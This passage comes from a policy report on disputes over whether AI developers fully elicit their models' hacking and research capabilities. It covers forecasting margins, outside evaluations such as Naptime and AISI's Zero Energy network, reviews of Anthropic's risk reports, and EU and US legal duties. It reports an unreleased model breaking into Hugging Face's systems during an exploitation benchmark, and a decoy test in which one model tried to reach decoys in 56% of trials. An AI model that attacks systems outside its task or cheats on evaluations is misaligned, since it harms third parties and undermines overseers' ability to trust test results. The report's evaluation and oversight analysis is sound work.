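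The size of a gain matters less if the developer had reason to expect one soon. If its own researchers had just found a way to double an unreleased model's hacking scores, the developer could not call the same discovery unforeseeable when outsiders published it two months later.

### When repeated overshoots show a biased method

A single result beyond the margin is only weak evidence that a developer's method underestimates later gains. If the developer accepts a 5% chance that each model will exceed its margin, it has a 40% chance of at least one such result among ten models, even if all its forecasts are sound. The chance of three or more is only about 1%, so three in ten would be strong evidence against the method, as long as they are separate failures. Three similar models that exceed their margins in the same month because of one new scaffold are closer to a single failure.

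The count has to include the models that stayed inside their margins, which seldom make news. It should leave out models that nobody seriously tried to improve, because the forecasts for those models haven't been tested. A reviewer can learn more by comparing the developer's central forecasts with what happened, because every properly tested model then provides evidence, not just the rare ones that exceeded their margins. If the central forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, five in a row would all be too low about 3% of the time.

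AISI has repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI hacking is improving. Its estimates track the length of task, measured in human working time, that leading models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed that trend too. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives a later doubling time of 67 to 91 days at the same token budget, and 40 to 50 days at a budget 20 times larger.

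The difference builds up quickly. If models can handle a one-hour task today, the November estimate implies about 1.7 hours in six months, while the later range implies between 4 and 6.6 hours. AISI had warned that its trend was not a prediction. The trend also follows new models, so it doesn't measure how much one released model will gain. But a developer that had used the November figure to schedule testing of its next model would have tested it far too late. After the second correction, the developer should also have expected that its next estimate might be too slow.

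Signatories of the European Code must learn from such a record, because Measure 4.1 requires their margin to take into account, among other things, the accuracy of past assessments. In the worked example, a developer whose forecasts had fallen short by an average of 6 points over six months would add those 6 points to its margin, lowering its alert level from 40% to 34%. The model that scored 36% would then need stronger safeguards or an earlier test. If the developer knew about the earlier errors and kept the alert level at 40%, its margin was too small at release, even if nobody ever got a higher score from the model.

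## Working through real cases

A reviewer can apply the tests from the earlier sections to each dispute in a fixed order. The list below is this report's synthesis, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it.

1. Which elicitation clause was in force when the developer released the model?
2. Did the outsiders test the same model on the same or comparable tasks?
3. What caused the gap: elicitation, or a difference in tasks, scoring or interpretation?
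4. Could the developer have used the outsiders' method when it ran its own tests?
5. Could the reference attacker have paid for the method and made it work?
6. Was the gain within the margin the developer owed for later progress?
7. Would the corrected result change the conclusion about a capability threshold?

Few accusations require answers to all seven questions. To prove that a developer broke a promise, a critic needs a clause, a fair comparison, and a method that the clause covers and the developer could have used. To prove that a safety decision was wrong, the critic has to show that the corrected result changes the conclusion about a threshold, whether or not the developer broke a promise.

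### Project Naptime and CyberSecEval 2

In April 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. In two parts, a model has to trigger memory errors in small programs. The models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence. In June, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, reported scores up to 20 times higher from a system called Naptime.

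Meta's prompt gave the model a program's source code and asked for a single string that would trigger the flaw, with no written reasoning. One of the programs reads four bytes as a number, four more as the length of a text, and then the text itself. The text has to overflow one block of memory and write four As into the next. GPT-4 answered with four Bs followed by a row of As. The program would read the first four As as a length of about 1.1 billion characters, fail to find that much text, and stop before reaching the flaw.

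Naptime let the model reason in writing, look up parts of the code, calculate exact inputs in Python and watch the program run in a debugger. It allowed up to 20 attempts of up to 16 steps each and checked automatically whether any had worked. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption, corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.12 |
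| Meta's prompt with an error detector, one attempt | Not reported | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.32 (with the detector) |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 (with the detector) |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 (with the detector) |

The comparison is unusually fair because Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's prompt themselves. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 on buffer overflows in the rerun, close to the 0.05 Meta had published, so a hidden difference in method can't explain the jump to 1.00.

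The headline result for memory corruption, a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, is less clear-cut. The 0.24 was the previous top score on the test, while GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16. Some tasks also had an unintended shortcut, since a model could crash the program just by entering a character the program didn't accept. When Glazunov and Brand removed the shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

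The gains on the two parts had different causes. On buffer overflows, Naptime's tools and room to reason account for 74.5 of the 98 points gained, and the extra attempts for 23.5, averaged over both orders of adding them. On the corrected memory tasks, 14 of the 43 points came from the error detector, which is mostly a change in scoring because it makes a program crash on errors that might otherwise pass unnoticed. Naptime and the extra attempts contributed 14.5 points each.

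Meta could easily have let the models reason in writing, since researchers had published the benefits by 2022 and it takes very few resources. Meta could not as easily have used Naptime's tools, because Google's specialists had been developing the system privately since mid-2023. An attacker who had those tools would probably have the resources to use them, since 20 attempts of 16 steps come to only 320 steps per task.

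Google's experts had set out to correct weak elicitation, but they also missed a simple improvement. They did not tell the model in Naptime's prompt that it had to exploit a memory flaw. Adding one sentence saying so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on buffer overflows from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

No framework bound Meta at the time, because it did not publish its first one until February 2025. Its voluntary White House commitments of July 2023 included testing models before release but set no standard for how thoroughly to elicit their capabilities. Glazunov and Brand also published no Naptime results for a Meta model. GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's model, and OpenAI had not produced the score that Google beat.

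The result also didn't overturn a safety decision. Glazunov and Brand wrote that these tools still needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work. Every program in the benchmark contains a flaw and takes its input in a known way, whereas a real researcher has to work out where to look. Meta's practical conclusion about the models of early 2024 may well have been right, even though its scores were poor evidence for it.

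Meta's test clearly understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do. Its ban on written reasoning was poor elicitation for a test meant to monitor the frontier, though it didn't breach any elicitation clause. It is less certain how much of the gap a competent tester would have closed in April 2024, because Glazunov and Brand did not test written reasoning separately from the tools.

### OpenAI's Astra and the UK's hardest network

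OpenAI reported a dangerous capability in Astra before outsiders demonstrated it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments. This was a sensible use of incomplete results, because a score that gives only a lower bound on a model's capability can justify caution before anyone has proved that the model reached the threshold.

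By 1 September OpenAI had moved from "cannot rule out" to a Critical designation. Astra might have remembered flaws from OpenAI's existing browser benchmark, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome, all disclosed between June and August. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In the expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser that had opened a web page, and it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

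Irregular, an outside evaluator, got less out of Astra than OpenAI did. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52% for evading detection, against 51% for Sol. These results don't refute OpenAI's rating, because a different set-up might have succeeded, and the two companies may define "fully hardened" differently. But if OpenAI had relied on Irregular's test alone, it would have had much less reason to rate Astra Critical.

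AISI published stronger outside evidence on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy contained no weak path for the model to find.

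| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could do the same with the released product, or that the attack would have worked against an alert security team.

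Zero Energy still supports OpenAI's rating. A single network can't establish that the models would succeed against many systems, but the Critical threshold also covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Zero Energy is good evidence that the models can devise such attacks, because they had to find a route that nobody had planted. According to Constantin, AISI also saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models were Critical.

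Even with 12 successes in 12 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 25%, and that figure applies only to this network. The table also shows that at least half of GPT-6 Astra's solutions took more than 42 hours, so a test capped at one day would have missed them, even though the model cost only a few hundred dollars to run.

Sol is the more useful test of OpenAI's elicitation, because a developer is more likely to be accused of rating a model too low than too high. In July, OpenAI placed Sol below Critical after finding that it could not carry out attacks on hardened targets from start to finish without help. Almost five months later, AISI reported that Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, also with its safeguards off. If Sol had the same extra access as the Astra models, its failure is stronger evidence, because the network was easier than AISI had intended.

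OpenAI's framework, which promised to use the best available scaffolds, covered all three releases. AISI tested the same models, except that its version of GPT-6.2 Astra was a pre-release one, and found no gap that needed explaining. The evidence that OpenAI rated the Astra models correctly is strong. The evidence for Sol's rating is weaker because it rests on failures. If Sol had failed all of ten attempts, for example, its true success rate could still plausibly have been as high as about 30%.

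OpenAI has a worse record with the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face's systems while agents were running ExploitGym. OpenAI admitted underestimating the model, but that doesn't mean it elicited the model badly. A test can bring out all of a model's hacking skill and still fail to show whether the model will attack something outside the test. OpenAI later built a test for this, using decoys around some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of trials and Astra in none. These figures measure how often the models tried to cheat, so they can't settle whether OpenAI had tested the unreleased model's ability too weakly.

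### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The factor of two mattered because it was part of a capability threshold. Anthropic also wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

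*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the two conditions for this threshold in the July version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic lists this updated threshold among the policy changes since its previous report, so a critic who applied the older threshold to the August report would be using the wrong version.

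In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed this threshold, which serves as an early warning.

METR had read a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using figures in the same document, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

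METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's because METR interpreted Anthropic's own evidence differently. It had not drawn any new ability out of Claude with a better scaffold or a larger budget, so the gap does not show under-elicitation. There is also no reference attacker to consider, because the danger comes from the company's own research speeding up. A better scaffold could matter to such a dispute if it made Claude a much better researcher, but nothing METR reported suggests that this caused the disagreement.

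The margin is the more serious problem. An estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of two, and the uncertainty is far larger than that. In a separate study of the situation in October, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3. If the August estimate had been equally uncertain, the chance that the true figure exceeded two would have been a little under half. Anthropic had reason to put the chance lower, because it thought its estimate was probably too high. Even so, readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" would not have guessed that the threshold was so close.

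It would be unfair to use the October study to judge what Anthropic should have known in August. The company kept developing its models in between, and the newer internal models raised the estimate. Mowshowitz also points out that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and didn't see the unredacted study, thinks the threshold has been crossed. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so the filing doesn't settle whether Anthropic had already met it in July.

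Outsiders can't settle this from public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it contained confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. That is better than disclosing nothing, but it doesn't let anyone else check the reasoning.

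Access of this kind is also new. In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the same August report. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider company data used in the November review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

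Anthropic's policy at the time promised to put "significant effort into investigating" the case for risk and into sharing the findings. The private estimate shows that the company did investigate, so the complaint is about the sharing. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate but left out its admission that the true figure might exceed two. Anthropic probably understated the evidence, and arguably failed to share what it had found, but this isn't evidence that it tested its models too weakly.

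Someone who thinks Anthropic's testing was too weak has a better case against the previous report. METR (2026) reviewed the February version in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Most of the autonomy tests had become too easy for Anthropic's models, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

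A developer whose tests have become too easy needs harder tests, and 16 opinions are a weak substitute. METR's criticism shows that the evidence was thin, but not that Claude Opus 4.6 could do more than Anthropic believed. An outsider would have to demonstrate that extra ability to show that the reported capability was too low.

### GPT-5 in XBOW's system

A critic would want a case with the same released model, the same test, a much higher outside result and a published reply from the developer. No public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to have all four. The best-documented candidate is XBOW's work in August 2025, when GPT-5 greatly improved the company's hacking system. OpenAI had already rated the model about level with o3.

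OpenAI's current framework was already in force, so it has a clause that can be applied here, and XBOW was using the model OpenAI had just released. But the two companies used different tests, so their results are not comparable and the size of the elicitation gap is unknown. OpenAI also did not have access to XBOW's private system at the time. A lone criminal would not have had the resources for such a system, though a well-funded group might have.

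A critic's strongest point is that XBOW's result was material to GPT-5's risk classification. OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity covers, among other things, a model that automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI did not treat any model as High in cybersecurity until February 2026, so it had placed GPT-5 below that threshold. With GPT-5, XBOW's system broke into nearly twice as many live targets as before. If that counts as automating finding and exploiting such flaws, the result was directly relevant to the classification.

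OpenAI has two good answers. First, XBOW's system had already been breaking into live targets with earlier models, so it is unclear how much of the automation should count as GPT-5's ability. Second, OpenAI's threshold requires the model to remove an existing bottleneck for attackers, while XBOW's result depended on software that attackers didn't have. Neither answer would have been very reassuring if a similar system had become public a month later. An outsider could have tested how much the result depended on XBOW's software by giving GPT-5 the best public hacking agent of the time and running it on the same targets.

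OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied publicly to XBOW, perhaps because XBOW hadn't disputed OpenAI's assessment. Giving XBOW early access to GPT-5.5 was a more useful response than a rebuttal would have been.

XBOW's result shows that OpenAI's description of GPT-5 gave readers a poor idea of what the model could add to a specialist system. It doesn't show that OpenAI tested carelessly, and on the public evidence OpenAI probably didn't breach the elicitation clause. It is harder to say whether GPT-5 should have counted as High. The answer depends on how much of XBOW's success came from the model.

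Two later results are weaker candidates. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found GPT-5.5 among the strongest models it had tested and only the second to complete one of its simulated network attacks. But OpenAI had by then begun treating its leading models as High, and breaking into a small, weakly defended network does not make a model Critical. If AISI had scored the model higher than OpenAI did, that would have been an elicitation gap, but it would not have changed the classification.

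AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 comes closer to contradicting a developer, but that dispute is about how Kimi ranks against rival models. Nobody has shown that Moonshot tested Kimi's own abilities too weakly.

### Whether anyone has proved a breach

No outside demonstration has publicly established that a developer broke an elicitation clause. Google's result came closest to proving weak elicitation, but no clause applied. In the XBOW case, a clause applied, but the companies used different tests.

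The clearest shortfall on record is one Anthropic found in its own review and admitted in October 2024. Astra's refusals on one biology test also suggest that OpenAI broke its promise to test a version that rarely refuses. This is still an inference, because OpenAI may also have run the test on a more compliant version and not published the result.

The lack of a proven breach is only weak evidence that developers keep their promises, because a critic could be right about a breach and still be unable to prove it. Several of the tests that decide a classification are internal, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its reviewers considered most important.

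## What an outside result obliges the developer to do

A developer that tested its model well can still break its promises later by ignoring what outsiders find. Most of its duties after release come from the European Code of Practice, and a few from its own policies. These duties apply even to capabilities that no reasonable tester would have found before release.

### Receiving the finding

Under Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories must keep gathering information about a model's capabilities after release. The Code suggests anonymous reporting channels, rewards for reporting flaws, public leaderboards, and watching forums and code repositories. A signatory can choose among these methods, but it must do enough to learn whether the risk is still acceptable. Several of its other duties start only when it becomes aware of a problem, so without this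 requirement it could put them off indefinitely by not looking.

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, to the model's written reasoning. The Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate, and it exempts models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. Signatories may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce risk, and may not train on the test runs without permission. Without these limits, a developer could teach the model to refuse the evaluators' exact prompts, and repeating the test would show little about how it responds to other prompts.

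A signatory may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they found. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, seriously endanger the public, use their findings as a threat, or ignore the signatory's published disclosure procedure. Under that procedure, the signatory can't delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. It can ask for a longer delay only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

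This protection may not cover someone with an ordinary account who beats a developer's score, because it applies to "independent external evaluators", which most naturally means people the company has accepted under its published criteria. It is also part of the rules on monitoring after release, so the 30-day limit doesn't clearly apply to agreements for testing before release. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under such an agreement, which required OpenAI's approval for publication.

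### Reproducing the result and rerunning the evaluation

None of these texts separately requires a developer to reproduce an outsider's result, but a developer can hardly meet its other duties without trying to. The developer is also best placed to reproduce the result, because it has the exact model version, the original tasks and its own logs.

Measure 7.6 determines when a signatory has to reopen its assessment. Each signatory files a Model Report, a detailed safety report, with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risk. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

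- One of the conditions under which the company had said its justification would fail has come about.
- The model's capabilities have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computing power at run time.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has caused a serious incident or a near miss.
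- Evaluation methods have improved materially, or other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

An outsider with a better scaffold or a larger budget can give the company grounds for an update even though the model's weights have not changed. Measure 1.2 then requires a full new risk assessment, though the company can reuse any parts of the old one that are still sound.

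A higher score from an outside test does not oblige a developer to update its report if the developer's justification still holds. OpenAI would probably not have to update its report over a better ProtocolQA score for Astra, because the model's biology rating would stay the same. OpenAI might have to if Astra did much better on a test like the internal research bugs, where a low score helped keep the model below a threshold.

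The Code requires the update within "a reasonable amount of time". Its other figures suggest, though they don't require, that a company should normally have an answer by the time the outsiders publish. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for an evaluation, and it lets a company delay publication for up to 30. A company that uses the whole delay has ten days to reproduce the result and 20 to rerun the evaluation.

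For its most capable models, a signatory also has to file an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities haven't changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model qualifies as similarly safe. A developer would have a weak case for claiming the first exception just because the model's weights are unchanged, since the Code's examples of what can change capabilities include additional tools and computing power.

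OpenAI similarly promises in its Preparedness Framework to reassess as elicitation techniques improve, but it sets no deadline. A critic could show a clear breach only if a technique had become well known and OpenAI had plainly done nothing in response. The critic has more grounds for claiming a breach under the Code, which OpenAI also signed.

Developers can object that they would never finish if they reran a test for everyone who claimed a higher score, especially since many such claims come from different tasks or from models that cheated. That is a good reason to start with claims that could change a conclusion about a threshold, and to ask for a reproducible set-up before spending much money. It doesn't justify ignoring a well-documented result that could change such a conclusion.

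### Revising the conclusion and correcting the record

If the new assessment finds the risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the company to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before continuing. The company may have to restrict access, add safeguards, or withdraw the model. It must then assess the risk again.

An outside result may also reveal that the company skipped testing it had promised. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must review its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that it isn't following the framework or that the framework has become inadequate. The review must cover every time the company failed to follow the framework, and why. If the company might fail again, it must also plan how to prevent that. Of the texts discussed here, Measure 1.3 comes closest to a duty to investigate an accusation of weak elicitation.

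Anthropic's policy includes a process for reporting noncompliance and an annual review, which covers whether the company followed its procedures but excludes substantive outcomes. A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic ran its evaluations and published its reports on time without asking whether those evaluations brought out what the model could do. Anthropic's staff caught such a failure in the policy's first year, but outsiders learned of it only because the company disclosed it.

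When a signatory updates its Model Report, it must include a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming the update. The public may see none of this, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A public system card could therefore still show an outdated score after the regulator has received the corrected one.

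A careful developer would add a dated note to the system card with the new score, the set-up that produced it and any change in its conclusion. It should do this even if the conclusion stands, since people will compare later models with the old score.

### How the law makes these promises enforceable

The Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, access models and recall them began on 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers OpenAI's o3 but not GPT-5, which came out a few days after the cut-off.

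Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that breaks the Code can still show in other ways that it complies with the Act, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that build products on a model have a formal right to complain. Other outsiders can only send the AI Office their evidence, with no guarantee that it will act.

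*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California's SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives the government power to check it. According to the National Law Review, a large developer must follow its published framework, review it every year, and update it within 30 days of a material change. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes.

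Those penalties also cover false or misleading statements, which may be the most useful part of SB 53 for outsiders. The statute excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Reporting a low score at release often meets that standard. Repeating the score a year later is much harder to defend if the company has itself reproduced a higher one.

Most of the evidence for such a case would be inside the company. *SB 53* requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting violations, and lets whistleblowers who win a case under its protections recover their legal fees.

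New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register, publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and adds that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027.

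Congress could override state laws like these, but in November 2026 both states were still going ahead with them. New York had just opened its registration portal, and the Carnegie report discussed how California should implement SB 53 while the federal government was still working through similar questions.

### Complaints so far

The four public complaints described here help predict how an accusation of weak elicitation against a developer would go, though none of them is such an accusation.

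In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, and the group said OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required for such models. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the requirement in the model's safety report. According to OpenAI, the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model could not, based on indirect tests and expert judgement, but acknowledged having no definitive test. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no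 outcome seems to have become public.

A developer could defend weak elicitation in the same way, by saying in the system card that "best presently-available scaffolds" had always meant something narrower. A clarification deserves weight if the company published it before running the tests. SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks, so they have little excuse for waiting until release day to reinterpret them.

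The Midas Project made a second accusation in September. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra. The company said it was "confident" that it complied. If the attorney general counted one violation per release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

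The two accusations relied on different documents. In February, the Midas Project treated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as legally binding. By September, OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework to fill that role. If the Midas Project was right in February, the Preparedness Framework's detailed elicitation clause was enforceable in early 2026 but may not be now. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, which gives a critic some basis for arguing that it is still binding.

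In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for an injunction under California's unfair competition law. The introduction to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with AI agents' attacks on outside systems, but deals mainly with the catastrophic risks that the companies themselves have described. The groups argue there that the companies have no reliable way to control their models. The law lets private groups sue, but they must show that they lost money or property, which would be hard for a researcher who has only beaten a benchmark score.

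California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI a few days later over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models and failed to follow its own internal policies. A state can therefore challenge what a company says about its testing without using an AI statute. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices he considers risky. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

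Bonta's office had announced a formal investigation in August and served a further subpoena in late September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If a state with subpoena powers has this much trouble getting records, an outsider should assume that it will have to prove its case with its own records.

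### What a usable outside report contains

The Code's list of what developers must tell the AI Office is a good starting point for outsiders too. It includes the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation methods, and the testers' access and resources. An outsider also has to show how their test differed from the developer's. The example below is invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model exceeds the developer's 60% warning line for hacking, though the system card reports 20% |
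| Model and tasks | The version released on 20 April 2027, on all 40 of the developer's tasks, with the same scoring |
| Comparison | 8 tasks solved with the developer's reported set-up, 26 with the new one |
| Set-up | A free public scaffold with its version number and settings, five attempts per task, 10 million tokens per attempt, no human help during runs |
| Cost | $2,000 for 200 runs, or $25 for each of 80 successful runs, plus 60 hours of one engineer's time |
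| Dates | Scaffold public since 9 January, developer's tests in March, outsiders' tests in May |
| Other attempts | Three other set-ups, all with lower scores |

The dates show that the developer could have used the scaffold, and the costs show that a small criminal group could probably afford it. Readers need the line on other attempts to tell how much the outsiders gained by picking their best result.

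The Code requires developers to give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, plus any especially informative runs. Outsiders should provide at least as much, including failed runs, a log of any hints people gave the model, and an explanation of how they checked the successful runs for cheating.

Some transcripts, such as those containing a working attack on widely used software or detailed help with a pathogen, are too dangerous to publish. Outsiders should send the full report to the developer and, if possible, to a government body such as AISI that can confirm the result. They should also prepare a public version, which can still give the score, the budget, the dates and the general type of technique. To be able to prove later what they had found, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld files, a short code that doesn't reveal their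 contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them.

If the attack uses an unknown flaw in real software, the outsiders should tell the software's maker before they publish anything that would help others find it. They should also keep a dated record of when they told the AI developer, because the 30-business-day limit runs from the day the developer learned of the findings.
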